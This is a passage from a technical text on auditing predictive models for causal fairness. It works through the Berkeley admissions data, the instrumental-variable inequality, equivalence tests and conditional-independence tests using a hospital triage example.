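So far, the question has been whether the context influences the prediction by any route, but sometimes only some routes matter. Suppose patients wait longer at night and get sicker while they wait. The hospital wants the model to mark those patients urgent, and would object only if the shift also affected the mark in another way, such as through the doctor's wording. The wait is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from context to prediction, and any influence that bypasses it is direct.

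The best-known case of this kind comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to 101 departments, and the university admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* recounts that the original 1975 study compared men and women within each department and found that their admission rates did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The study attributed the overall gap to social pressures on women's choices and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

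Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

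Together these departments admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (45%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30%), according to the University of Toronto's *STA429/1007 F 2004 Handout 3* (2004). Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to them.

Department A is an exception to the finding about individual departments. Its admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men, a gap of more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

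### Four hypotheses without hidden causes

In this example the admissions committees take the place of the model. C is the applicant's sex, D is the department, and Ŷ is the decision, with 1 for admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* starts from three equations with independent noise terms:

- C = N_C.
- D = g(C, N_D). Men and women may choose departments at different rates.
- Ŷ = h(C, D, N_Ŷ). The decision may depend on the department and directly on sex.

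Conditioning on department choice, D, blocks the path C → D → Ŷ, so an auditor must leave D out of the adjustment set when testing for total influence but condition on it when testing for direct influence. Conditioning on D treats the influence through department choice as acceptable, which is a value judgement that some fairness researchers reject.

Let Ŷ(c, d) be the decision an applicant would receive with sex set to c and department set to d, and let Ŷ(d) be the decision with only the department set. "Sex has no direct influence" can then mean four things:

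- **Graphical:** the causal graph has no arrow from C to Ŷ.
- **Counterfactual:** P(Ŷ(c, d) = Ŷ(d)) = 1 for every c and d.
- **Interventional:** P(Ŷ(c, d) = 1) = P(Ŷ(d) = 1) for every c and d.
- **Observational:** Ŷ ⊥ C | D.

The graphical and counterfactual hypotheses are equivalent, because the arrow is missing exactly when changing sex in h never changes a decision, apart from cases with probability zero. Both imply the interventional hypothesis, because if no decision changes, the rates don't change either. Without hidden causes, the interventional hypothesis implies the observational one, because the recorded rate P(Ŷ = 1 | C = c, D = d) equals P(Ŷ(c, d) = 1) for every combination of sex and department that occurs. If every combination occurs, the interventional and observational hypotheses are also equivalent.

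Although the hypotheses differ in strength, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves that all four allow exactly the same observable distributions. If the observational hypothesis holds, the distribution factors as

P(C, D, Ŷ) = P(C) P(D | C) P(Ŷ | D).

Imagine a university where applicants choose departments in the same way, but each department admits people by a lottery at its recorded admission rate. This university would satisfy all four hypotheses, and if the Berkeley data satisfy the independence, its data would have the same distribution as Berkeley's. The Berkeley data would then be compatible with every hypothesis, whereas a violation of the independence would contradict all four. A single conditional-independence test therefore serves for all four hypotheses, and no other test on the same three variables could tell them apart.

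A summary that averages over departments can miss differences within them that the conditional-independence test detects. Pearl illustrates one such summary, the natural direct effect, by imagining that the women kept their choice of department but wrote "male" on the application form. At the men's rates, the six departments would have admitted about 556 of the 1,835 women, compared with the 557 they did admit. The natural direct effect is close to zero because the women's advantage in department A offsets their lower rates in C and E. The conditional-independence test compares the sexes within each department, so it would reject independence because of department A.

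### Two unfair models that pass

A rejection refutes all four hypotheses if there are no hidden causes. Passing the test directly supports only the observational hypothesis. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* gives two models that pass even though sex directly influences admissions decisions.

One is a version of the exclusive-or model. Half the applicants are women, and there are two departments, both coded 0 or 1. Let

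Ŷ = C ⊕ D ⊕ N_Ŷ,

where N_Ŷ is a fair coin. Each department admits half its men and half its women, so the data pass. But with the department held fixed, changing an applicant's sex always reverses the decision. The interventional hypothesis holds in this model, while the graphical and counterfactual hypotheses fail.

In the other model, every applicant is a man and applies to the same department, which decides by Ŷ = C ⊕ N_Ŷ. If men are coded as 0 and women as 1, and N_Ŷ is 1 for 10% of applicants, the department admits 10% of the men and would have admitted 90% of any women. The data pass the test because they contain no women to compare with the men. Even the interventional hypothesis is false in this model.

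*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* concludes from these examples that passing the test leaves the causal hypotheses "undecidable". The interventional hypothesis is undecidable after a pass only when some combination of sex and department is missing. The graphical hypothesis is much harder to confirm. Unless each department admits everyone or no one, admission rates can be equal even if some individual decisions would change with the applicant's sex.

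Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests*, propose tests with a third outcome for such situations. An ordinary test can only reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it. Failing to reject doesn't distinguish data that are possible only if the hypothesis is true from data that are possible whether it is true or false. The third outcome, "unidentifiable", is for the second kind of data.

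The triage hospital can use the same idea when it doubts ignorability. In the earlier file of 2,000 patients, half came at night, and the model marked 500 of those urgent. If everyone had come at night, those 500 would still have been marked urgent, so the urgent rate would have been at least 25%. It would have been at most 75%, if the model had marked all the day patients urgent as well. These bounds hold whatever the hidden causes, so the rate would have reached 20% but not 80%, while whether it would have reached 50% is unidentifiable.

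### Why the test fails with a hidden cause

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley analysis on the grounds that an unrecorded variable might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. His example was the applicant's state of residence. Technical skills are another candidate, since they influence which department people apply to and whether they get in. If U is the hidden cause, the equations become D = g(C, U, N_D) and Ŷ = h(C, D, U, N_Ŷ).

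The department is now a head-to-head node on the path C → D ← U → Ŷ, so conditioning on it opens that path. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to two departments, half of each sex have strong grades, and both departments admit exactly the applicants with strong grades. Women with weak grades rarely apply to engineering, but many men with weak grades do:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
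|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 120 | 80 (67%) | 70 | 60 (86%) |
| History | 80 | 20 (25%) | 130 | 40 (31%) |

The committees ignore sex, yet both departments admit women at a higher rate than men. An auditor who tested whether admission is independent of sex given the department would wrongly conclude that sex had directly influenced the decisions. The gap in Berkeley's department A could have the same explanation if the 108 women who applied there were unusually well qualified.

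The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose engineering still admits all its men with strong grades but rejects 13 of its 60 women with strong grades, more than a fifth of them. It then admits 47 of 70 women, or 67%, the same rate as for men, so comparing the rates would not reveal the discrimination.

If the university had recorded grades, the auditor could condition on both grades and department. Without grades, the auditor needs a test that is valid whatever the hidden cause is.

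### The instrumental-variable inequality

A hidden cause can explain only so much. Let q be the share of all applicants whom engineering would admit if everyone applied there. If sex has no direct influence on the decision and is independent of the hidden cause, then q is the same for men and women. This gives a limit in three steps:

1. P(D = engineering, Ŷ = 1 | C = man) ≤ q, because the men whom engineering admitted are among those it would admit if all men applied.
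2. P(D = engineering, Ŷ = 0 | C = woman) ≤ 1 − q, because the women whom engineering rejected are among those it would reject if all women applied.
3. The sum of these two probabilities is therefore at most 1.

The same argument works with the sexes exchanged and for any department. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper first published in 1995, combines all these limits in one formula:

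max_d Σ_y max_c P(D = d, Ŷ = y | C = c) ≤ 1.

The probability is the share of all applicants of sex c who applied to department d and received decision y. Its denominator includes applicants to other departments. For each decision, the inner maximum takes the larger of the two sexes' shares. The sum adds these maxima for admission and rejection, and the outer maximum takes the largest sum across departments.

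The formula takes its name from instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate effects despite hidden causes. An instrument affects the outcome only through a treatment and is independent of the hidden causes that the treatment and outcome share. In a drug trial where some patients do not take the drug they were assigned, the assignment is the instrument, the drug actually taken is the treatment, and recovery is the outcome. If sex has no direct influence on admission, it is also an instrument, with the department as the treatment.

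The triage hospital example can also illustrate a violation. We take 100 patients from each shift, all of the same severity, and assume that ignorability holds. The hidden cause might be frailty, which affects both how long patients wait and what the doctor writes about them.

| Wait | Urgent by day | Not urgent by day | Urgent at night | Not urgent at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under four hours | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
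| Four hours or more | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For short waits, the larger urgent share is 60% (by day) and the larger non-urgent share is 60% (at night), for a sum of 1.2. For long waits, the sum is 0.1. The left-hand side of the inequality is the larger sum, 1.2, so no hidden cause of wait and mark can account for these data. If every patient had a short wait, the urgent rate would be at least 20 percentage points higher by day than at night.

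The engineering and history table, by contrast, satisfies the inequality, as it must. Of the 200 men, 80 applied to engineering and were admitted, and of the 200 women, 10 applied to engineering and were rejected. These shares add up to 0.45. The shares for men rejected and women admitted add up to 0.5. For history, the two sums are 0.55 and 0.5. An auditor can ignore combinations that use the same sex twice, because they add up to the share of that sex who applied to the department, which cannot exceed 1.

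A violation can come from direct influence or from an association between the instrument and the hidden cause. Pearl points out that randomising the assignment in a trial rules out such an association, so a violation then indicates direct influence, such as patients reacting to the assignment itself. If a placebo rules out direct influence instead, a violation indicates selection bias. The sex of graduate applicants is not randomised, so *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* assumes that sex shares no hidden cause with department or decision and that selection into the file causes no bias. That is a strong assumption, for the reasons Fawkes and colleagues gave about law school applicants.

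### How much the inequality can detect

Every fair model, meaning one without direct influence, satisfies the inequality. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves the converse, that every distribution satisfying the inequality comes from some fair model, when the context and the decision each have two values, the mediator has finitely many, and both contexts occur. Earlier work had proved this only for a mediator with two values.

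The proof uses the fact that, for fixed shares of men and women, the distributions that satisfy the inequality form a solid with flat faces. Each corner of the solid describes a population in which all the men apply to a single department and get the same decision, and all the women apply to a single department, possibly a different one, and get the same decision. If men and women apply to the same department, the decision is the same for both. None of these populations requires direct influence. Every other distribution in the set is a mixture of corners, so a population that mixes the corresponding types of applicant will produce it, also without direct influence.

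With a hidden cause, the counterfactual and graphical hypotheses are still equivalent to each other and stronger than the interventional one. All three still allow the same observable distributions, which are now exactly those that satisfy the inequality. So the auditor still needs only one test for the causal hypotheses, and an ideal version of it uses all the information about them in the three recorded variables.

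Bhadane and colleagues note that when the context has more than two values, the inequality is in general not sufficient. Data from a hospital with three shifts could therefore satisfy it even though no model without direct influence fits them. Pearl conjectured that if the mediator is continuous, any data could come from a model without direct influence, and Bonet (2013) proved that instruments are untestable when the variables are unrestricted. A hospital that records exact waiting times therefore cannot rely on this test. Grouping the times into short and long does not help, because the shift might affect how long patients wait within each group, and through that the mark.

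Even where the inequality is the best possible test, it may detect only very large effects. Suppose a share s of the patients on each shift have a short wait, and their urgent rates on the two shifts differ by g. The larger of the two sums is then s(1 + g), so the data violate the inequality only if

g > 1/s − 1.

When 90% of patients on each shift have a short wait, as in the table, a gap of more than 11 percentage points is enough. When the share is 75%, the gap must exceed 33 points. At 50% or below, no gap is large enough.

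### The verdict on Berkeley

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* tests the inequality on the six largest departments with a Bayesian method. Each of the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision has an unknown probability. The method starts from a flat prior, which favours no set of probabilities over any other, and updates it with the recorded counts. It then draws a million sets of probabilities from the posterior and checks whether each set satisfies the inequality.

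None of the million draws violated the inequality, so the 95% confidence interval for the posterior probability that it holds runs from 1 − 3.69 × 10⁻⁶ to 1. The lower limit stayed the same when the researchers varied the prior's parameter from 0.01 to 100,000. A frequentist test found no violation either.

The inequality would have held however much the six departments discriminated, so these numbers are not evidence of fairness. The left-hand side is largest in department C, at 0.32. That department drew 12% of the men and 32% of the women. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the left-hand side would have been only 0.44, and the maximum for every other department is lower.

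This also explains why the choice of prior made no difference. At its highest setting, the prior outweighs the 4,526 applicants in the data and pulls all 24 probabilities towards equality. Applicants spread evenly over six departments also satisfy the inequality easily.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* therefore concludes that fairness cannot be decided from these data if hidden causes are possible. Allowing for selection bias would not change this conclusion, because it only adds to the models that could have produced the data. Bhadane and colleagues applied a three-outcome test to these data. They first confirmed that both sexes appeared in the data and then found that the inequality was satisfied, but this result does not show whether the committees were fair.

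The range of possible direct effects shows how little the data reveal. If a share a_w of all women applied to department d and got in, and a share r_w applied and did not, and a_m and r_m are the same shares for men, then the difference in admission rates if everyone applied to d, women's minus men's, lies between

a_w + r_m − 1 and 1 − r_w − a_m.

The inequality holds exactly when this range includes zero for every department. For department A, where women had the clear advantage, the range runs from −84 to +80 percentage points, so the committee could have strongly favoured women, strongly favoured men or ignored sex.

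For a treatment with two values, Pearl derives stricter inequalities by assuming that if the instrument changes anyone's treatment, it does so in the same direction for everyone. A similar assumption for department A is that every woman who applied there would also have applied as a man. If sex had no direct influence on admission, the share of all women who applied to A and were admitted could then not exceed the corresponding share of men, and the same would hold for those who applied and were rejected. The shares admitted are 5% of women and 19% of men, and the shares rejected are 1% of women and 12% of men, so the data pass this test too. The other five departments also pass if, for each, we assume that every applicant of the sex that applied there less often would also have applied as the other sex.

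Whether data on doctoral distinctions at a Dutch university refute fairness depends on whether hidden causes can be ruled out. Among 5,239 doctoral students between 2011 and 2021, 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women graduated cum laude, and the gap persisted within academic fields. The conditional-independence test refutes fairness if nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of field and the award. If such a cause is possible, the instrumental-variable inequality is the relevant test, and again none of a million posterior draws violated it. Because the distinction is so rare, the men's advantage could cause a violation only if more than 93% of all women were in one field and graduated without the distinction.

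## Running the test on finite data

The earlier sections mostly covered the case of a file so large that chance has no effect. A real file gives only estimates of the urgent rates, and the estimates for two shifts will rarely be equal, even if the model is invariant to the shift. An ordinary significance test is designed to detect a gap larger than chance would explain, but a hospital that wants to certify its model needs evidence that the gap is small.

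### Why failing to reject is not enough

Suppose the file contains 200 severe patients from each shift, and the model marks about half of them urgent. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.05,

so the 95% confidence interval extends about 9.8 percentage points on either side of the observed gap. If the observed rates are equal, an ordinary test does not reject independence, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 9 points in either direction. A model with a true gap of 5 points would pass this test about 83% of the time. With 20,000 patients from each shift, the interval shrinks to about ±1 point.

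An auditor who treats non-rejection as a pass therefore rewards hospitals for keeping few records. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) reports simulations in which small samples produced many false passes. The simulations tested 210 sets of four variables, and a set passed if the test did not reject the hypothesis that the outcome had the same distribution in all five environments, conditional on that set. This hypothesis was true for at most one set. On average, 25 sets passed with a sample size of 500, and four passed with 2,000.

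When the dataset is very large, by contrast, an ordinary test will reject a model over a gap too small to matter, as with M-bias.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first fixes a tolerance δ, the largest gap the hospital will accept. The null hypothesis is now that the true gap is δ or more in either direction, and the auditor rejects it if the whole confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original.

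With a 95% interval, a model whose true gap equals the tolerance gets through about 2.5% of the time at most. Many analysts use a 90% interval, which raises this to the conventional 5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the two kinds of test can give quite different answers:

| 95% interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 4 | Does not reject equality | Gap is within tolerance |
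| 1 to 4 | Rejects equality | Gap is within tolerance |
| −3 to 12 | Does not reject equality | Undecided |
| 7 to 15 | Rejects equality | Gap exceeds tolerance |

In the earlier table of 1,000 notes from each shift, the model's rates were identical across shifts at each severity, but the intervals for the gap between shifts are ±4.8 points for mild patients and ±7.3 points for severe ones. The hospital could therefore certify a tolerance of 5 points for mild patients but not for severe ones. If a model has no gap and its rates are near 50%, the hospital needs about 2,600 patients per shift at each severity for a 90% chance of certifying 5 points at that severity. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of patients needed.

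The interval has to lie within the tolerance at every severity, because gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in an average over severities. This requirement needs no correction for multiple testing. If the gap is too large among severe patients, for example, the model can be certified only if it passes the comparison for severe patients, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, however many other comparisons there are. But the requirement also makes good models more likely to fail. If a model with no gap has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent strata, it passes in all ten only 35% of the time.

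The tolerance depends on how much harm a gap would do, so it cannot be derived statistically. A hospital might accept a gap of 5 percentage points among mild cases but only 2 among severe cases. The tolerance applies only to the difference in rates, so the flip rate can be much higher even when the gap is within the tolerance.

### Continuous adjustment variables

If S includes a variable such as blood pressure, measured so precisely that no two patients have the same S, the auditor has to compare patients with similar S. This requires an assumption about how the rates change with S. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no useful test can avoid such assumptions. Suppose S is continuous and a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution for which Ŷ ⊥ C | S holds. Then, whatever the sample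 size, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution for which independence fails, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

The theorem applies even if the prediction and the context are both yes-or-no variables, because only S has to be continuous. If S is discrete, such as low or high severity, the auditor can avoid the difficulty by running a separate test for each value of S.

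*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem with two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. In a similar hospital example, S is a numerical illness score, and the model marks more patients urgent at night than by day at the same score. A second hospital could have the same data, except that the thirtieth decimal of the score is always even by day and odd by night. There, the exact score determines the shift, so the mark and the shift are independent given the score. A test that doesn't use the thirtieth decimal cannot distinguish the two hospitals, so if it avoids rejecting in the second, it cannot reject in the first. A test that does use it would have the same problem if the information were in the fortieth decimal instead.

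Positivity would rule out this example, but the hidden digits could encode the mark instead of the shift. The score would then determine the mark, so independence would hold even though both shifts occur at every score.

The two hospitals can differ statistically by more than a tiny amount. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. But the event depends on where the digits are hidden, which the auditor can't tell from the file.

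An auditor can reasonably assume that rates vary smoothly with S, since a nurse's score is unlikely to encode the shift in its decimals. He and colleagues show that, for kernel tests, the difficulty comes entirely from estimating how the prediction and the context depend on S. If the auditor knew both relationships exactly, a simple test would control false positives at any sample size and detect any dependence given enough data. The common tests differ mainly in which relationships they estimate and how much errors in those estimates affect the result.

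### Comparing rates within strata

If S has only a few values, the auditor can use a permutation test:

1. Calculate the gap between the shifts in each stratum, divide it by its standard error, square the result, and add up the squares.
2. Shuffle the shift labels among cases in the same stratum and calculate the sum again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Count the shuffles whose sum is at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

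If the mark is independent of the shift at each severity, every arrangement of the labels within a stratum is equally likely. The original sum is then no more likely than any shuffled sum to be among the largest 5%, so the test's false-positive rate is at most 5% in files of any size.

How the auditor combines the strata affects what the test can detect. *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess, 2025) includes the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test among the early methods. This test pools the strata to test whether their common odds ratio is one, and it works well when the effect has the same direction in every stratum. But it would detect nothing in the earlier model whose effects cancel across severities if the patients at each severity were split evenly between the shifts. Squaring the gaps before adding them prevents this cancellation.

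An auditor can divide a continuous S into bins and use the same test. However, if the night patients in the "severe" bin are sicker than the day patients in it, an invariant model will fail the test. Narrower bins reduce this bias but leave fewer patients in each. The number of strata also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 strata, and a stratum contributes to the test only if it contains patients from both shifts.

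### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test that uses regression instead of strata. We code night and "urgent" as 1, and day and "not urgent" as 0.

1. Fit one regression that predicts the mark from S and another that predicts the shift from S. Any regression method is allowed, including machine learning.
2. For each case, subtract the predicted mark from the actual mark and the predicted shift from the actual shift. Multiply the two residuals to get Rᵢ.
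3. Calculate T = √n × (average of the Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Rᵢ), where n is the number of cases.
4. Reject independence at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Under conditional independence, the products average zero, and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in a large sample if the regressions are accurate enough. The bias in T depends on the product of the two regressions' errors, so neither regression has to be very accurate. The product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, which happens if each shrinks faster than 1/√n.

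For example, suppose the file has 10,000 cases, with rates near 50%, and both regressions predict 10 percentage points too high for half the patients and 10 points too low for the other half. The errors multiply to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for every patient. The standard deviation of the products is about 0.25, so T averages √10,000 × 0.01/0.25 = 4, and an invariant model would almost always fail the test. If the errors were 1 point instead of 10, T would average only 0.04.

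The test can detect only dependence that leaves a non-zero average covariance between the residuals. Like the pooled test, it misses the model with cancelling effects when half the patients at each severity come on each shift. If the model gives numerical scores, the test also misses an effect that spreads the scores out without changing their average. An auditor can weight the products of the residuals by S so that effects in opposite directions no longer cancel. For scores, an auditor can also apply the test to several yes-or-no variables, such as whether the score exceeds 0.5 and whether it exceeds 0.9.

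Testing whether the residuals are fully independent, not just uncorrelated, can lead to rejection even when the two variables are independent given S. Shah and Peters give an example in which both residuals are more variable at some values of S than at others, so large residuals tend to occur together.

### Kernel tests

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. For ages, it might be 1 if two patients are equally old and close to 0 if they are decades apart. The kernel-based conditional independence test, or KCI, uses kernels to look for many forms of dependence at once. In the formulation by He and colleagues, it works as follows:

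1. Represent each prediction and each context by a large set of features, and use regression to subtract the part of these features that S predicts.
2. For every pair of cases, multiply three numbers: how similar the two cases are in S, how similar their prediction residuals are, and how similar their context residuals are.
3. Average the result over all pairs.
4. Compare the average with a threshold for what chance would produce under independence. One way to get the threshold is a wild bootstrap, which multiplies each case's contribution by random noise and recalculates the average many times.

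With sufficiently rich kernels, the true value of this average is zero only under conditional independence, so in principle the test can detect any conditional dependence. Because it uses similarity in S, it can detect effects whose direction varies with severity. He et al. show that the generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of KCI, with simple kernels that treat all patients as equally similar in S.

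HSCIC, the training penalty that Quinzan and colleagues use, is also a kernel statistic. It falls as the dependence weakens, which is all a developer needs from it. An auditor also needs to know how large it gets by chance when the model is invariant, and the penalty alone does not provide this threshold.

KCI has a reputation for rejecting too often. According to He and colleagues, the main cause is error in the regressions. Both regressions are usually smooth functions of the same S, so their errors tend to coincide, which looks like dependence between prediction and context. The rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but this bias doesn't shrink unless the regressions improve, so adding test cases alone eventually makes a false rejection almost certain. In one of their simulations, the false-positive rate was 21% when the regressions and the dependence under test involved the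 same component of S, and 10% when they involved different ones.

The kernel for S also matters. If it treats very different patients as similar, effects in opposite directions cancel, but if only nearly identical patients count as similar, each patient has too few others to compare with. Earlier work often reused the kernel from one of the regressions, which may suit prediction but not detecting dependence. He and colleagues suggest choosing the kernel that gives the most power on a separate part of the data, but this can favour a kernel that picks up regression errors. When they trained the regressions on only 200 cases, some kernels had greatly inflated false-positive rates, and selecting for power tended to pick them. With 1,000 training cases, the rate stayed under control for every kernel they tried.

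*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) reduces the bias by splitting the data, using auxiliary data and, where possible, fitting simpler regressions. For auxiliary data, the triage hospital might have old admission records that list severity and shift but no longer include a note. These records cannot show how the model marks patients, but they can improve the regression of shift on severity. Splitting the data does not solve the problem on its own, according to He and colleagues.

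### Predicting the shift from the mark

Conditional independence also means that the mark does not help predict the shift once S is known:

P(C = night | Ŷ, S) = P(C = night | S).

Athey and colleagues base several tests on this. In the cancelling example, with half the patients at each severity on each shift, 60% of the mild patients marked urgent came at night, compared with 47% of the other mild patients. Among severe patients, 44% of those marked urgent came at night, compared with 60% of the rest. The mark helps predict the shift at both severities, and a prediction model can learn a different direction of effect for each severity, so the effects no longer cancel.

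Their simplest test is a conditional randomisation test, which requires P(C | S):

1. Split the file in two. On one half, train a model to predict the shift from the mark and S, weighting each case by the inverse of the probability of its shift given S.
2. On the other half, calculate the weighted mean squared error of the predictions.
3. Keep the predictions fixed, draw a new shift for every case from P(C | S), and recalculate the error. Repeat this many times.
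4. Reject independence if at most about 5% of the redrawn files give an error as low as the real one.

If P(C | S) is correct, the false-positive rate is at most 5% at any sample size. A poor prediction model only makes the test less likely to detect dependence. The test works well if the hospital assigned patients to shifts with known probabilities. Otherwise, the hospital has to estimate them, and Athey and colleagues warn that even small estimation errors can invalidate the test.

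They therefore propose debiased tests for observational data, which are much less sensitive to small errors in P(C | S). One resembles the generalised covariance measure, but replaces the mark with the shift predicted from the mark and S. If this prediction is accurate, its covariance with the actual shift, given S, equals its own variance given S. A variance cannot be negative, so positive and negative values cannot cancel when the test averages over S. The method uses one part of the file to learn the prediction, another for the regressions on S, and a third for the test. It also adds a little random noise to the statistic. Without this noise, the statistic could have almost no variation when the mark and the shift are independent given S, because the mark then adds nothing to the prediction, and the normal approximation would fail.

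Athey and colleagues compared the debiased tests with a joint Wald test, a conventional test for average effects, in simulations with weak effects. In one design the effect varied between people but averaged about zero. With 500 cases and five outcomes, the Wald test detected it 5% of the time, no more often than chance, while the debiased tests detected it 56% to 63% of the time. With 2,000 cases the debiased tests always detected it. In a design with a non-zero average effect and 500 cases, the Wald test detected the effect 99% of the time and the debiased tests 83% to 86%. KCI and the generalised covariance measure also did better than the debiased tests when the average effect was non-zero, so an auditor has reason to use a debiased test together with one of these other tests.

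The debiased tests need fairly large datasets to control false positives. One of them rejected a true hypothesis up to 15% of the time with 500 cases and 30 outcomes, and at most 8% of the time with 2,000 cases. The randomisation test, which used the true probabilities, had a false positive rate between 3% and 6%. These tests are useful for a model with many outputs, such as risk scores for 30 conditions, but they work only when the context variable has two values.

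### Contexts with different patients

Poor overlap lets a model pass an exact comparison because there is nothing to compare. Tests based on regression can err in the other direction, because they still compare the contexts by extrapolating, and errors in the extrapolation look like dependence. Patel measured this with 2,000 cases from five environments whose covariates differed strongly. The outcome depended on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, so every rejection given those causes was a false positive. The tests should have rejected 5% of the time. The columns show three ways of generating the outcome:

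| Test | Linear | Monotone | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Comparison within groups that have similar predicted outcomes | 49% | 50% | 24% |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 6% | 2% | 16% |
| Flexible regression, groups with similar covariates | 7% | 6% | 9% |

The generalised covariance measure did worst because it requires predicting the environment from the covariates, which almost determined the environment here. Patel attributes the failure to this lack of overlap, but much of it seems to come from a regression that was too smooth for these data. Weakening the regularisation made the regression less smooth and reduced the false-positive rate from 100% to 13%.

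Grouping cases by predicted outcome fails instead because it can put different kinds of patients in the same group. A patient with a high fever and one with a head injury can have the same predicted rate of urgent marks. If head injuries are more common at night, an error in their predicted rate looks like an effect of the shift.

Patel adopted the last test in the table, which shuffles environment labels only among cases with similar covariates. Its false positive rate is fairly close to the intended 5%, but it has much less power. When Patel added an effect of the outcome to the adjustment set, which destroys the invariance, the test detected the violation 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the same regression without groups.

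### P-values as scores

Some researchers use invariance tests to choose a model rather than certify one. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) look for sets of variables such that the true label's distribution, conditional on those variables, is the same in every environment. They use a test's p-value as an invariance score, discard sets that score below a threshold, and then consider how well the remaining sets predict the label. One of their methods averages predictions based on several sets so that a single mistaken test doesn't decide the result.

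They tried this on a laboratory light tunnel, where a simulated opponent could change some sensor readings to lower the average prediction. Only one set of variables met both the invariance and accuracy requirements in the three training environments. Once the opponent could choose from at least a tenth of the 49 available settings, no other set they compared gave a lower prediction error.

P-values are useful for this kind of screening because predictive accuracy provides a second check, but they are a poor way to certify that a model is invariant. If a model is invariant and the test is well calibrated, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.9 doesn't indicate more invariance than 0.3. It is also easy to get a high p-value from a small dataset, even when the model is not invariant.

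### Errors in the adjustment variables

Confidence intervals do not account for mistakes in S. In the earlier hospital example, 20% of day patients and 60% of night patients are severe, and the model marks 20% of mild and 70% of severe patients urgent on either shift. Suppose the nurse gives 10% of patients the wrong grade, regardless of severity or shift, while the shift and the note depend on true severity.

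| Nurse's grade | Truly severe by day | Truly severe at night | Urgent by day | Urgent at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| High | 69% | 93% | 55% | 67% |

The model now has a gap between shifts of about 6 points among patients graded low and 12 among those graded high, although it would treat patients of the same true severity the same on both shifts. True severity is now a hidden cause that the grade only partly captures. More data would make the false failure more certain. In other cases, the same kind of error could hide a real effect.

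The hospital can ask senior staff to regrade a sample of patients without telling them the shift or the model's mark. If their grades are reliable, they show how many of the patients the nurse gave each grade are truly severe. For each shift, this gives two equations with two unknowns, the urgent rates for truly mild and truly severe patients. In the example, solving them recovers 20% and 70% on both shifts. The calculation assumes that, among patients of the same true severity on the same shift, the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the model's marks. If tired nurses make more mistakes at night, the hospital also needs separate error rates for the two shifts.

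### Carrying out an audit

An auditor can combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Fix the question.** Choose S from the causal graph and set a tolerance for each severity before looking at the model's marks. An auditor who tries several sets or tolerances and reports the most favourable one will certify too many models.

2. **Use new notes.** Exclude any notes that the developers used to train or tune the model. A model trained with an independence penalty can have nearly equal rates on its training notes and quite different rates on new ones.

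3. **Check S.** Find out where both shifts occur, restrict the comparison to those patients, and regrade a sample to measure the errors in S.

4. **Choose the test.** If S has few values, compare the rates in each stratum and calculate intervals. If S is continuous or has many components, combine the generalised covariance measure with a test that can detect effects in opposite directions. These tests can refute independence, but certifying a tolerance still requires an interval for the gap in each group of patients the certificate covers.

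5. **Split the file where necessary.** Use one part to choose bins or kernels, or to train a model that predicts the shift, and another part for the test. The generalised covariance measure is an exception. Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting its regressions on the same cases as the test, because prediction errors tend to be smaller there.

6. **Allow for notes by the same doctor.** Keep each doctor's notes in the same part of the file, and calculate intervals by resampling doctors instead of notes. Suppose ten different doctors on each shift write 20 notes each, and marks on notes by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05. The interval for 200 notes per shift then widens from ±9.8 to ±13.7 points.

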